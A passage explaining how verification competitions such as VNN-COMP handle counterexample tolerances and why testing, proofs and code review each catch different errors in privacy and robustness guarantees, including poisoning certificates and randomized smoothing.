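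To allow for inexact numbers, earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verifiers, accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a property allows changes of up to 0.1 and the network first fails at 0.10005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one verifier could correctly prove the property while another returned an accepted counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues describe the new rules for 2026, which require the input to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any other program's claim to have proved the property. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot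 be used to refute other programs' claims. The reference run also involves rounding, so a case very close to the boundary could still give a different result on another machine.

### Which errors testing can find

Testing works best when the violation is large and the tester can build an input that exposes it. Missing noise, extra training steps and a wrong sampling rate all leave traces in the finished model or its gradients. Simple checks can also help. If one example can move a batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient can't be longer than s times the batch size, and the code of Stevens and colleagues failed this check. Simulation can also expose faulty statistics. Dorseuil and colleagues ran 10,000 audits at a time on artificial scores with a known μ and counted how often the bound was too high.

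Passing a test is weak evidence for these guarantees, because they cover every record or every perturbation and a test tries only a few. Attacks would probably never have exposed the missing factor of R in the poisoning certificate. Known poisoning attacks typically alter far more records than these certificates cover, so a certificate that is too large by a few records gives the same experimental results as a correct one. Finding the error required checking whether each theorem's assumptions held where the proof used it. Testing is more useful for tuned smoothing, where an attack might find a counterexample, but only a proof can rule one out.

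In backpropagation clipping, the proof was right but the code was wrong, so checking the proof would not have found the error. The computer-checked Lean proofs for *Dual Randomized Smoothing* likewise establish its theorems, but they do not show that a program draws its noise as the theorems assume. Finding the shuffling problem required comparing the proof with the code, and the problem persisted for years even though Abadi and colleagues had described it in the original paper.
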